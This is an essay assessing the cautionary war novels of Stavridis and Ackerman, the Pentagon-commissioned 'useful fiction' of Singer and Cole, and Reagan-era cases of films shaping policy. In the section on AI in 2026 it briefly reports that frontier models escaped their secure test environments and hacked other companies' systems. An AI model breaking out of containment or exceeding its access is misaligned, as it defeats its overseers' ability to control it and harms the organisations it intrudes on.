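# Stavridis and Ackerman's case for fiction as a warning about future war and AI

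## The three novels and why their authors chose fiction

James Stavridis, a retired American admiral, and Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and former Marine, have written three novels about disasters that could strike the United States this century: *2034* (2021), *2054* (2024) and *2084* (2026). They call the books cautionary fiction, meaning stories of a possible disaster told to help a country avoid it, not to forecast it. In interviews over more than five years, they have argued that governments fail to prepare for what they have not pictured, and that a story can help them picture it. Some defence officials agree and commission fiction of their own. Whether such stories change what officials do is a separate question, which historians and psychologists have addressed.

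### The authors and the books

Stavridis spent 37 years in the US Navy, commanded NATO's forces from 2009 to 2013 and then ran the Fletcher School, Tufts University's graduate school of international affairs. He had published nine works of nonfiction before he tried a novel. Ackerman did five tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, won the Silver Star and turned to literary fiction; one of his novels was a finalist for the National Book Award. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How an admiral and a war vet-turned-novelist teamed up* (2021), Stavridis took the idea of a US-China war novel to Scott Moyers, his editor at Penguin Press, in the fall of 2018. Moyers told him that he was not a novelist and suggested Ackerman, whom Stavridis already knew through Fletcher. The two tried writing one chapter together, enjoyed it and continued. They still outline each chapter together, after which Ackerman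 usually writes the first draft and Stavridis fills in and revises.

*2034* opens in the South China Sea, where an American commodore stops to investigate a trawler that seems to be in distress. Chinese forces attack her ships, Iran captures an American pilot who has lost control of his jet, and a cyberattack blacks out the East Coast. The war escalates to an exchange of tactical nuclear weapons. Neither side really wins, and India comes out ahead. In *2054* an American president collapses during a speech, perhaps the victim of remote gene editing, and the dispute over his death brings the country close to civil war while several powers race to merge human biology with AI. *2084* sets a bloc led by the United States and China, by then allies, against equatorial nations ruined by climate change that demand land as reparation.

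### The case for fiction

Ackerman told the Los Angeles Times in March 2021 that Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Covid pandemic were all failures of imagination, disasters that struck because officials had not pictured them. He therefore called imagination a "national-security imperative". He made the same point that spring at a Carnegie Council book talk, where he described the novel as a kind of inoculation. In The New Yorker's *“2034,” a Cautionary Tale of Conflict with China* (2021), he said that the country has plenty of intelligence and hardware but often lacks imagination.

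Stavridis supplies the method. *2034* is cautionary, he told the Carnegie Council audience in 2021, and he hopes it is not predictive. Once a reader accepts that a war in 2034 is possible, the reader can "reverse-engineer" it: start from the bad outcome, ask which decisions led there, and work back to the ones that a government could still make differently today. An audience member asked him for specific steps on China, other than multilateral talks, and he gave five for the United States:

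1. Understand China better, since the Chinese understand Americans better than Americans understand them.
2. Build a network of allies, partners and friends, so that the contest is no longer one country against another.
3. Improve in science and technology, including cyber, space and AI.
4. Repair the divisions at home.
5. Keep imagining distinct outcomes, so that steps like these come to mind at all.

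The five steps are sensible advice, but only the second clearly comes from the story, because the America of *2034* has almost no allies left. Stavridis thinks that may be the darkest thing in the book. Any strategy paper of the period could have recommended the other four. The novelists chose both the disaster and its causes, so working back from the disaster mostly recovers what they already believed. Stavridis likes to say that big doors swing on small hinges, and the plot depends on small things such as a commodore's imperfect decision and a president's fear of looking weak. The five steps hardly address these. Earlier the same evening, he had offered the remedy closest to the plot, which was for the United States, China and Russia to hold talks on setting up a system of deterrence for cyberattacks, like the one for nuclear weapons.

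The line between caution and prediction is also less firm than the two men make it sound. Stavridis said in that talk that trend lines were driving the two countries toward war. When the interviewer in Ark Media's *How does a war with China start?* asked why he had settled on 2034, he gave an estimate of how long China would need to build up its carriers, AI and quantum computing. He added that fellow four-star officers had told him the date was too late. This is a reasoned forecast, and it probably has to be, since nobody would change policy to avoid a disaster they thought had no real chance of happening. He told Publishers Weekly in 2024 that the "strategic arc" has to hold up, but that readers will forgive details such as the one-term Pence presidency in *2034*.

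In Carnegie Council's *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024), Stavridis gave three reasons for presenting these ideas in a novel. The first reason was that a writer can express ideas through characters, which leads readers to think about those ideas more deeply. Ackerman made a related point two months later in Audible's *The Man Who Led NATO is Trying to Frighten You*, an interview with the journalist Peter Bergen. People forget what they hear and remember how it made them feel, he said, so a story stays with them when an editorial does not. Psychologists have tested a similar idea in research on absorption in stories. But Stavridis had told the Carnegie audience in 2021 that people who think of their favourite book will remember its characters and forget the details of the plot. If he is right, readers may forget what a book like *2034* teaches about escalation,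 because that lesson depends on plot details such as who fired first, who answered, and why each answer went a little further than the last.

His second reason is freedom from what he calls the "straitjacket" of nonfiction, where an author must footnote everything and someone may find a mistake twenty years later. In fiction "you can splash a little more paint around the canvas". This is a convincing account of why he enjoys writing novels, but the same freedom can also weaken a novel as a warning, because footnotes help a sceptical reader check whether the danger is real. Later in the conversation, Stavridis accepted a limit on this freedom. He said that novels about the future should go easy on explaining technology, partly because explanations lead readers to object that a device could not exist by 2054, which puts the author back in the straitjacket.

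Stavridis also argued that fiction reaches more people. In the same 2024 talk, he said a wonderful policy book might find a thousand readers, whereas he thought 300,000 or 400,000 people had read *2034*. Speaking with Bergen, he lowered the figure for the policy book to 117. Bergen was not quite persuaded, and pointed out to listeners that more than 700,000 people had watched a nonfiction talk by Stavridis on global security. The comparison therefore somewhat overstates the novel's advantage, since Stavridis can draw a large audience without one. It also leaves out who the readers are. A policy book may do more than a bestseller if its thousand readers include the staff who write the defence budget. The case for a novel is stronger where a policy depends on the public, as raising money for a distant danger usually does.

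The last claim is historical, and the trilogy depends on it most. Stavridis says he conceived *2034* by looking back at the Cold War, at films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and at novels such as Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, John Hackett's *The Third World War* and Mark Rascovich's *The Bedford Incident*, in which an American destroyer hunts a Soviet submarine. He told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that these works helped people imagine how terrible a war would be, motivated them to avoid it and helped them build deterrence. In 2024 he told Bergen, "I think literature helped us avoid that." Ackerman agreed "wholeheartedly" and added that both sides had done the work of imagining a nuclear war. Neither man named a leader or a decision that a story had changed, though historians have found a few possible examples.

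Stavridis and Ackerman agree on much of this, but they want somewhat different things from a novel. Stavridis told Audible that "the power of the project is to frighten people". Ackerman is warier of messages. He said at the Carnegie Council in 2021 that he does not like reading didactic books, and that neither he nor Stavridis was trying to tell readers what to think. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Coffee or Die Magazine asked them whether *2034* was didactic art. Stavridis called it a cautionary tale that ought to curb enthusiasm for conflict. Ackerman said a novelist should not decide for the reader which characters are good or bad, but should let each make a case, "as if they're stepping out on the stage". Both say the villain of the book is war itself. Ackerman dislikes lessons, yet he came up with the national-security imperative, and a book written to inoculate a country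 is meant to influence its readers. Perhaps he wants readers to fear the war and to make up their own minds about the people in it.

By the time *2084* came out in May 2026, the argument had become broader and blunter. Ackerman had earlier spoken of three disasters caused by a failure of imagination, but the notes to The Chuck ToddCast's *Interview Only w/ Elliot Ackerman & James Stavridis* attribute to the pair the belief that major disasters "almost always" stem from one. The earlier claim that a policy book gets a thousand readers became "nobody reads policy books" in Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Admiral Stavridis on NATO and the World of 2084*. Stavridis now said that Orwell's *1984* and Huxley's *Brave New World* were the two books fundamentally in his mind throughout the trilogy, and that stories can change how people feel about a crisis and so affect policy. Orwell and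 Huxley suit the later volumes better than *The Bedford Incident* does, but they warned against a kind of society rather than a single event, so it is much harder to say whether the warning worked.

His advice changed too. In 2021 all five steps he recommended were for Washington to take. In 2026 he wanted concessions from both sides: China should leave Taiwan alone and drop its claim to the whole South China Sea, and the United States should stay out of China's internal affairs. His advice on AI changed more sharply. In 2024 he told Bergen that the United States had to win its race with China. Two years later he said that governments needed to get control of AI agents "pretty damn fast", and that working with China on this would be a really good idea.

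### Was imagination what failed?

"Failure of imagination" can mean that nobody thought of a disaster, or that people thought of it but didn't act. In *Imagining the Next World War*, the podcast host jeffs2009 (2021) introduced Stavridis by saying that the pandemic, 9/11 and Pearl Harbor had all been imaginable and that aspects of them had appeared in fiction long before, but still attributed such events to a failure of imagination. The difference matters to a novelist who hopes to prevent the next disaster, because a novel can give officials a picture they lacked but may not help if they already had it and did not act.

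The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the standard study of the oldest case. She found that American officials had many warnings, including decoded Japanese cables and tracked ship movements, but received them amid a mass of conflicting or mistaken reports, which she called noise. "There was as much noise as there were significant sounds," she wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. Much of the noise pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some of the real signals, security rules kept others from being shared, and nobody at the centre pieced them together. Yet in March 1941 the army and navy air commanders in Hawaii, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, had written that the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu would come by air, probably from carriers.

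So the picture existed in a file, but the economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book gives Ackerman more support. Schelling thought the danger lay less in misreading signals than in a "poverty of expectations". Officials fix on a few dangers because they are familiar, whether or not they are the likely ones. In 1941 everyone expected a Japanese move into Southeast Asia, and it happened, but officials failed to take a second possibility seriously while they watched the first.

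Ackerman is right that the 9/11 Commission blamed a failure of imagination. Its 2004 report lists failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, in that order. But the same chapter describes many people who had imagined such an attack, or something close to it. The North American air-defence command had planned exercises against aircraft used as weapons, though it expected them to come from overseas. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had worried about an attack from the air on the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, and told the commission that the idea came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. In 1998 Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said that they could scramble fighters but would need the president's authority to act and had no mechanism for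 getting it in time, and the exercise ended without a solution.

Clarke's experience is some of the strongest evidence both for and against Stavridis and Ackerman's case. A thriller did alert a senior official to the danger, as they say a thriller can. He then turned the idea into an exercise that revealed the gap, but the gap stayed open. The commission mainly criticized the intelligence agencies for never working through how an enemy might use aircraft and what signs to look for beforehand. It recommended making imagination routine, even bureaucratic, which is closer to a staff procedure than to a novel.

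The pandemic fits Ackerman's description worst. Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which a respiratory virus from China spread around the world by air travel and killed 586,000 Americans. The draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and trouble getting supplies. The same month, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners held a tabletop exercise, Event 201, about a new coronavirus. Britain's 2016 exercise for an influenza pandemic, Cygnus, had concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. The host of the Ark Media interview, who himself called Covid a failure of imagination, recalled that George W. Bush had read a book by John Barry, the historian of the 1918 influenza, some fifteen years before Covid, and that concern about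 preparedness had then spread through the Bush administration. Governments had the scenario, in some cases down to the family of virus, but did not pay to fix the problems the exercises had exposed.

Stavridis and Ackerman can reasonably reply that a scenario in a file, or in one specialist's head, has not yet reached the people who make decisions. Schelling saw this problem. In a passage that SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces, he says that planners ought to allow for a wide range of contingencies, but that the planners who count also have alliances to manage and budget hearings to attend, and "are also very busy". Few of them will read an exercise report outside their own field, but some might read a short thriller on a flight. Ackerman hinted at this reply when he told Bergen that the subjects of the trilogy were "not quite as richly imagined" as nuclear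 war had been. On this view imagination is a matter of degree, and a danger can be known without being vividly or widely imagined. Britain's Covid inquiry gave the reply some support in 2024, when it found that the government had planned for influenza and so prepared for the wrong pandemic, a failure very close to Schelling's "poverty of expectations".

I would call this reply the better version of their claim, if it were theirs; it does change the claim, though.

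## The armed forces' "useful fiction" and the AI in the novels

Two other American writers, Peter W. Singer and August Cole, have built a business on the problem Schelling described, that officials are too busy to read about dangers outside their own field. Singer is a strategist at the think tank New America, and Cole used to cover the defence industry for The Wall Street Journal. In 2015 they published *Ghost Fleet*, a thriller with research endnotes in which China seizes control of space, launches cyberattacks on American F-35 fighters, sinks much of the Pacific fleet and occupies Hawaii.

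### The rules of FICINT

Singer and Cole call this kind of writing useful fiction, or FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence". Cole coined the second term on the model of HUMINT and SIGINT, the intelligence agencies' names for reports from human sources and for intercepted signals. In 2020 Cole and Singer, in *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, compared the method to hiding spinach in a child's fruit smoothie. The research is the spinach, and policymakers who shrug off white papers will take it in with the story. The article also gives the rules that separate FICINT from other fiction about the future:

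- The story contains no "vaporware", the software trade's word for products that companies announce and never deliver. Any technology in it must already exist or be in development.
- It keeps to a realistic timeline. More than a generation or two ahead, change could go in so many directions that the writer is in effect describing magic.
- It takes place in the real world, where people behave as real people would and plans go wrong.
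- The writer does as much research as a nonfiction book would need, and cites it.

They also insist on a proper story. Someone once approached them wanting to write a *Ghost Fleet* for American health policy but had no plot or characters, and the project went no further. In *P.W. Singer and the Power of Useful Fiction*, an episode of the podcast Revolution in Military Affairs from the end of 2024, Singer gave slightly stricter versions of the first two rules, saying that the technology must be feasible and the setting must fall within the next generation.

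Cole and Singer say that even the most futuristic device usually already exists in some laboratory, so the vaporware rule excludes very little. The rule also requires only that a device exists or could soon exist, not that it would work well in a war.

### Who commissions the stories

Useful Fiction, the company that Singer and Cole founded, sells commissioned stories, workshops, graphic novellas and executive briefings. It lists the US armed services, NATO, intelligence agencies and Fortune 500 companies among its clients. In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, Singer and Cole (2025) report over 60 partners.

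Their clearest attempt to influence policymakers is a 2020 short story, "A Warning From Tomorrow". Congress had set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to propose a national cybersecurity strategy. According to Cole and Singer, the commissioners worried that officials would ignore their 182-page report, just as officials had ignored long reports on terrorism before 9/11. The report therefore opened with the story instead of a preface. Its central character is a congressional staffer who has to draft legislation after a wave of cyberattacks on Washington, and the commission's actual proposals come directly after the story. This is very close to what Stavridis means by reverse-engineering, except that the report includes the remedies along with the imagined disaster. Congress enacted many of the proposals within a year, including a national cyber director in the White House. This doesn't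 show that the story persuaded anyone, though, because the commission's two chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, sat in Congress and could promote the proposals there themselves.

Much of the other work does not warn of anything. The US Army commissioned a novel, *Task Force Talon*, to teach the doctrine in its operations manual through the story of a major who ends up in a large war soon after joining a new unit. According to Army Times' *Army taps Ghost Fleet authors to write novel on multi domain warfare* (2024), Singer told an army audience that such stories cast an organisation's members as "heroes in this story of change, rather than victims of it". The Marines' special operations command published Ellsworth's *Arctic Urgency*, a story written with mentoring from Singer and Cole, to help readers picture one of its operational concepts. The latest commission,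 *Operation LOCK-IN* (June 2026), follows special forces on an irregular mission with technology that will soon be available. In *Envisioning the Future of SOF Warfare*, Singer (2026) said that US Special Operations Command had asked for the scenario.

In most of these projects, the client already knows what it wants readers to accept. Stavridis and Ackerman started *2034* themselves, and the novel criticises American conduct, which might be harder to do in a commissioned story. They call their books cautionary fiction and do not use Singer and Cole's label, although American University's *Book Review of 2034* treats the novel as part of the same genre.

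### What *Ghost Fleet* is said to have changed

Most of the evidence for the book's influence comes from its authors. In their 2020 article, Cole and Singer wrote that more than 75 military and government organisations had invited them to brief on its lessons, including the White House, the CIA and NATO. The head of the US Navy read an early copy and shared it with other admirals, to ask what they would do in its scenarios. At a meeting in the Joint Chiefs' secure room, another admiral yawned and said the book had kept him up at night, partly because an endnote showed that a danger to his own programme was real. The admiral beside him promised to look at the book, which eventually led to an investigation to fix the weakness. The navy later gave the name "Ghost Fleet" to a $3.6 billion programme for uncrewed ships. In 2025 the two men added that useful fiction had helped make the case for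 "literally billion-dollar investments that wouldn't have been approved otherwise".

The ship programme's name is weak evidence, since sailors were calling mothballed ships a ghost fleet long before the novel. The anecdote about the yawning admiral is better evidence because it includes a plausible mechanism, which is that he could not dismiss the scene as invention once he had seen the source. If the story is right, the footnotes that Stavridis was glad to escape did much to persuade the admiral. But Cole and Singer do not name the admiral, the programme or the weakness, so nobody else can check the story, and it promotes a service that they sell.

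Other witnesses make smaller claims for the novel's influence. Jacobsen, writing as an air force colonel at Air University, says in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* that it had an outsized impact in the defence world and that numerous commanders asked subordinates to read it. Jacobsen thinks its greatest contribution may have been to popularise the idea that a war with China was possible, but adds that it complemented an existing push in Washington to turn towards the Pacific. Stavridis himself, some years before his own first novel, called it a "startling blueprint for the wars of the future". Army Times reported that the book prompted workshops and discussions in the Marine Corps, though the article's writer disclosed past consulting work for Useful Fiction. Officers certainly read the book and talked about it, but the claim that it changed policy rests almost entirely on its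 authors' word.

The practice has kept growing anyway. In February 2026 the news site Defense One (2026) launched "Fictional Intelligence", a monthly column of short stories by Singer and Cole. Singer described them as "not predictions, but tools for better thinking about today and tomorrow", which is nearly Stavridis's formula. *Across the line* (Singer and Cole, 2026), the October story, depicts infantry, armour and robots fighting together. The same month, the writer Matt Gallagher drew up a reading list for the US Air Force Academy's Institute for Future Conflict, which published it as *Imagine and Adapt* (2026). The list includes *Ghost Fleet*, but Gallagher reserves the phrase "gold standard of the genre" for the trilogy by Ackerman and Stavridis.

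### The trilogy under the feasibility rule

Stavridis and Ackerman never agreed to follow Singer and Cole's rules, but the rules are a reasonable way to judge how much of the trilogy's technology a planner should take seriously.

*2034* came out 13 years before the war it describes, well inside the time limit. AI stays in the background, and the plot depends on cyberattacks. Chinese hackers shut down the White House's systems and cut off an American naval group's communications, and hackers seize control of an F-35 near Iran. Hacking of this general kind exists. Singer and Cole said in 2025 that two Chinese campaigns against American networks, known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, pointed to a "catastrophic status quo". But their rule for hacking is stricter than their rule for gadgets, because a character may exploit only a weakness that researchers have already exposed. *2034* has no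 notes showing whether the F-35 has such a weakness.

Reviewers with military experience had doubts. Nagl (2021), in a review titled *2034*, thought every American officer should read the novel, but found it unlikely that the country's cyber defences would be so open to surprise. Jacobsen borrowed another reviewer's phrase, "cyber magic", and called the Chinese plan "curiously free of friction". This lack of friction breaks the rule about plans going wrong more clearly than it breaks the one about vaporware. Jacobsen also found cyber magic in *Ghost Fleet*, despite that novel's endnotes.

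*2054* is set 30 years after its publication, about as far ahead as Singer's version of the rule allows. Stavridis said in 2024, on the podcast of New York Stock Exchange owner Intercontinental Exchange, that new articles about remote gene editing kept appearing while he and Ackerman wrote. He reasoned that the body replaces many of its cells every few days and that an attacker who could get into this process could do great harm. Doctors already use gene editing, but they have to deliver the editing molecules into the patient's cells, and the novel's assassins apparently do without that step. Stavridis's biology is also imprecise, because cells lining the gut last only days but most neurons last a lifetime, and replacing a cell does not give an outsider a way in. Remote gene editing therefore combines a real technology with a delivery method that nobody has, which is roughly what Singer and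 Cole mean by vaporware.

The singularity is harder to judge. Stavridis took the idea from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and uses the word to mean the merging of biology with computing and AI. It more commonly means the point at which AI improves itself beyond human control. Implants that connect brains to computers exist, so the merger has begun in a very small way, but "in development" could cover almost anything between those implants and the merger in the novel.

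*2084* is set beyond the time limit, in the decade that Cole and Singer chose when they mocked weapons programmes and war games that "confidently plan into the 2080s". Ackerman told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that *2054* was on the fringes of science fiction and that *2084* would be firmly inside it. Yet the main AI in *2084* is perhaps the most feasible invention in the trilogy. Zacks, in *War, Climate, and AI Collide in "2084"*, describes Beginner's Mind, an AI engine that India runs for the equatorial alliance and that writes the alliance's strategic, operational and tactical plans. At a pivotal moment Joko, the Indonesian fleet commander, alters a feint that the AI had planned, because decades at sea have taught him how the enemy will read it. Later a report from a human source sets off events that Beginner's Mind could not have anticipated. Zacks, a former CIA officer, was heartened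 by this. Software that helps to draft military plans is easy to imagine in 2026, but it is much less certain that an admiral's experience would still beat the software in 2084.

### What the authors say about AI, and AI in 2026

Stavridis and Ackerman began *2054* before ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public, and Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that its arrival left them feeling "a little bit vindicated". In the same conversation, Stavridis compared AI to the printing press, electricity and nuclear power, which brought both harm and great benefit. Neither man proposed stopping AI development. When a host asked whether the book meant that science should avoid certain paths, Stavridis answered that AI "is here" and that "we have got to steer it as best we can".

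Ackerman expected states to race to merge human and technological consciousness. He said the first country to do so would have a vast advantage, which makes the contest zero-sum and a matter of great-power politics. One of the hosts objected that her students thought technology companies and billionaires were in charge. Ackerman replied that the novel does have a powerful private equity group, but that governments drive the technologies they want to back.

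He also worried that as biology and technology merge, lived reality becomes hard to tell from manufactured reality. A democracy, he said, cannot work without some basic agreement about what is true. In *2054* that agreement breaks down over the president's death. Stavridis went further and said there were no trusted sources left. He thought AI might one day help by checking facts, but people would then have to agree on who writes the algorithm.

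By late 2026 the part about truth had held up well. Singer and Cole said in 2025 that a new *Ghost Fleet* would contain far more information warfare, because the American public and government had become more vulnerable to it. The part about states had held up less well, because although Washington and Beijing compete over AI, private companies build the leading systems. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) points out that the Pentagon's own systems rest on AI models that companies have released to the public. He argues that adversaries can copy the models' abilities without breaking into anything. If Elbaum is right, arriving first may bring a smaller and shorter advantage than Ackerman assumed.

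The companies also caused some of the alarm. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) wrote in October of recent revelations that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their secure test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. In the two 2024 interviews, Stavridis and Ackerman mostly feared what people would do with AI. Stavridis, for example, said that someone would eventually weaponise all of it. They said much less about AI acting against its makers' wishes.

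The forecast dates for AI have also moved. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a lesser version, "Minimal AGI", a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to a November report on Digg. These forecasts concern machine intelligence, not its merger with human biology, so they don't refute the novel's date. Kurzweil had expected human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The novelists centre their story on the singularity, but governments now have to deal with the prospect of human-level AI.

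Stavridis's general defence against this sort of complaint is that only the "strategic arc" must hold up. He told Publishers Weekly that tactical examples would be "very hit or miss", but that the place of AI and biotechnology in the rivalry between great powers was holding up "right in front of our eyes". That is a fair defence of the hijacked jet and the one-term Pence presidency, but it works less well for the timing of AI or for who controls it, because these belong to the strategic arc. A government that worked backwards from 2054 might think it had decades to prepare and that other governments were its main concern. In 2026 Stavridis demanded quick control of AI agents, which suggests that he no longer thinks there is so much time.

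The war on Iran that began in February has also tested the warning in *2034* about what Nagl calls "overreliance on technology". According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the officials are right, the novel warned about the right weakness but imagined a different failure. Its commanders must navigate and fire their weapons by hand after their systems go dark, whereas the officials describe people trusting a working system too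 much. Singer and Cole came closer to this in 2025, when they criticised the promise that AI would lift "the fog of war" and pointed to flaws in its data. Joko's correction of Beginner's Mind looks hopeful by comparison, because a commander needs time to question a machine before he can overrule it.

### Do these novels help policymakers?

Kathryn Urban, who wrote the American University review as a graduate student, concluded that *2034* was unlikely to be of real value to decision-makers. She judged it against three weaknesses that the historian Lawrence Freedman finds common in fiction about future war: the wish to see the good guys win, the belief in a knockout blow, and a preference for sweeping thriller plots over focused analysis. In her view, *2034* avoids the first two but not the third. She also thought the war starts from unlikely assumptions, such as that China would deliberately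 provoke the United States to settle its claim to the South China Sea.

Jacobsen offers the best answer, suggesting that *2034* be read as a parable about hubris and miscalculation rather than as a realistic scenario. An implausible hack doesn't ruin a parable as long as its leaders misjudge each other in believable ways. Urban's own review supports this reading. She praised the scenes in which Chinese officials describe American naval patrols as trespass, because they invite Americans to imagine a foreign fleet off their own coast. Cole made a similar case for *Ghost Fleet* in an interview that the Atlantic Council republished, arguing that readers can learn from a white paper what an adversary might do, but a novel lets them see the situation as the adversary does. I think this answer works for *2034*, but it limits what the novel can teach officials. They can learn caution from a parable,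 but not which network to repair or how soon AI will matter.

Jacobsen's comparison of the two books also shows that the feasibility rule guarantees little. *Ghost Fleet* followed it and cited its sources, yet Jacobsen calls the invasion of Hawaii outlandish and notes that the risk of nuclear escalation is nearly absent. *2034* is weaker on technology, but the danger of nuclear war is present throughout. The rule applies to technology, while the larger errors in *Ghost Fleet* concern what governments would want and fear. Singer and Cole object to being read as enthusiasts for technology and say they meant to show the danger of misplaced faith in it. They also mention a Chinese officer who reviewed *Ghost Fleet* for a military college and took it as an attempt to justify an American build-up for war, which suggests that readers in another country can see a warning as a threat.

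The Danish scholar Anders Engberg-Pedersen has a broader objection. His *The National Security Novel* (2025) traces how Singer and Cole's genre gradually merged literature with policy and military strategy. *Redskab i sikkerhedens tjeneste* (2026) describes a workshop that Singer and Cole ran in Tampa in 2022, where 40 soldiers learned to turn threat scenarios into short stories. The article's introduction calls it striking how much the genre's imagined futures resemble one another. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that fiction will correct a failure of imagination, because forty vivid stories about much the same war could leave their readers with the "poverty of expectations" that Schelling described.

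## Cases in which a story reached a national leader

The Cold War fiction that Stavridis admires varied more than the stories Engberg-Pedersen studied, and its writers wanted different things from their readers. At the end of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, the last survivors of a nuclear war wait in Australia for the fallout, and no preparation could have saved them. General Sir John Hackett, a former commander of NATO's northern army group in Germany, wrote *The Third World War* (1978) with several other experts to persuade the West to prepare more. In his story, the Soviet Union invades West Germany in 1985, and NATO narrowly holds because it has strengthened its conventional forces in the previous years. Nuclear missiles destroy Birmingham and then Minsk, and the Soviet Union falls apart. Hackett believed NATO would be less likely to need nuclear weapons if it could fight without them.

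Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that this literature helped to create "regimes of deterrence". That description suits Hackett better than Shute, but NATO's defence ministers agreed in 1977, the year before Hackett's book came out, to aim for spending increases of about 3% a year, and nuclear deterrence was by then decades old. Hackett may have helped to keep the public behind a policy that governments had already chosen.

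The best-known cases of a story reaching a national leader involve Ronald Reagan, a former film actor. As president, he watched films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights and sometimes talked about them at work.

### Reagan and *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan had seen a tape six weeks earlier, and in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October he called the film "very effective" and said that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country needed a strong deterrent to make sure that such a war never happened, a conclusion that people who credit the film with changing his mind tend to leave out when they quote the entry. On 18 November he dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would "take it over"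 as an argument for its existing policy. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC after the broadcast. According to Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy*, Shultz said the film showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and that American policy had been based on this for decades.

The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, makes a much larger claim in *TWELVE WORDS THAT CHANGED MY LIFE*. He writes that Reagan came to power believing in a winnable nuclear war, that the film blew his mind, and that he then flew to Iceland and signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with Mikhail Gorbachev. But the 1986 Iceland summit ended without a deal, and the two men signed the treaty in Washington in December 1987, four years after the film. Reagan had also said in an April 1982 radio address, well before he saw the film, that a nuclear war "cannot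 be won and must never be fought".

Reagan's tone towards Moscow did soften at about this time, most visibly in a televised speech on 16 January 1984. An article in the National Security Archive attributes the change to a different scare. In early November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, which some Soviet officials may have thought was cover for a real attack. According to the article, Reagan then realised how threatening his own rhetoric sounded. This explanation, the main alternative to the film, is also disputed. Arms Control Wonk (2009) finds it plausible but calls the evidence indirect. War on the Rocks quotes a 1988 account in which Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, played down the effect on the president of a Soviet double agent's reports of a war scare. McFarlane said Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid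 or pretending to be frightened.

A third influence that autumn was a briefing on the actual American plan for nuclear war, which Reagan called "a most sobering experience" in his diary entry of 18 November. In his 1990 memoir he wrote that the events in the briefing resembled those in the ABC film in several ways. This may be the best evidence that the film mattered to him, though it is modest. Years later he still connected the two, and the film had given him pictures to go with the military's abstractions. But in the same diary entry, he and Shultz discuss opening channels to the Soviets because Reagan thought they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them, and he does not connect this with the film. In Brunet and Fryers's *'Can anybody hear us?'* (2023), the historian Luc-André Brunet says it would be an exaggeration to claim that the film changed the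 course of the Cold War, and calls it one factor among many in Reagan's turn.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

The case for *WarGames* is stronger because it begins with a specific question from the president and ends with a signed directive. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer of NORAD, the North American air-defence command, and nearly starts a third world war while thinking he is playing a game. Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, in a White House meeting about a new missile and arms talks, Reagan put down his index cards and described the plot at length while some legislators hid their smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey replied a week later, "the problem is much worse than you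 think".

Memos, working groups and studies followed. Fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of telecommunications and computer systems. Kaplan calls this sequence the first time a president or a White House directive had discussed what later became known as cyber warfare. The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016) quotes a New York Times article that drew on interviews with participants and on documents in the Reagan Library to describe the same events.

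One objection is that specialists already knew about the danger. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in a 1967 paper that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and move around in it. Vessey got his answer quickly because he passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) and knew how such break-ins were done. President Carter had signed a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977. The government would probably have adopted some policy on computers eventually.

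But Ware had also advised the film's writers. They doubted that a military computer would be open to an outside phone line, and he told them that some officers left a port open so that they could work from home at weekends. His warning reached the president through two screenwriters, after the Pentagon had neglected it for years. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* adds that chance and connections helped. One of the writers, Lawrence Lasker, was the son of old friends of the Reagans, which gave him access that few people with a warning about national security have. He spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway, signalled that he would call her, and arranged the screening the next day.

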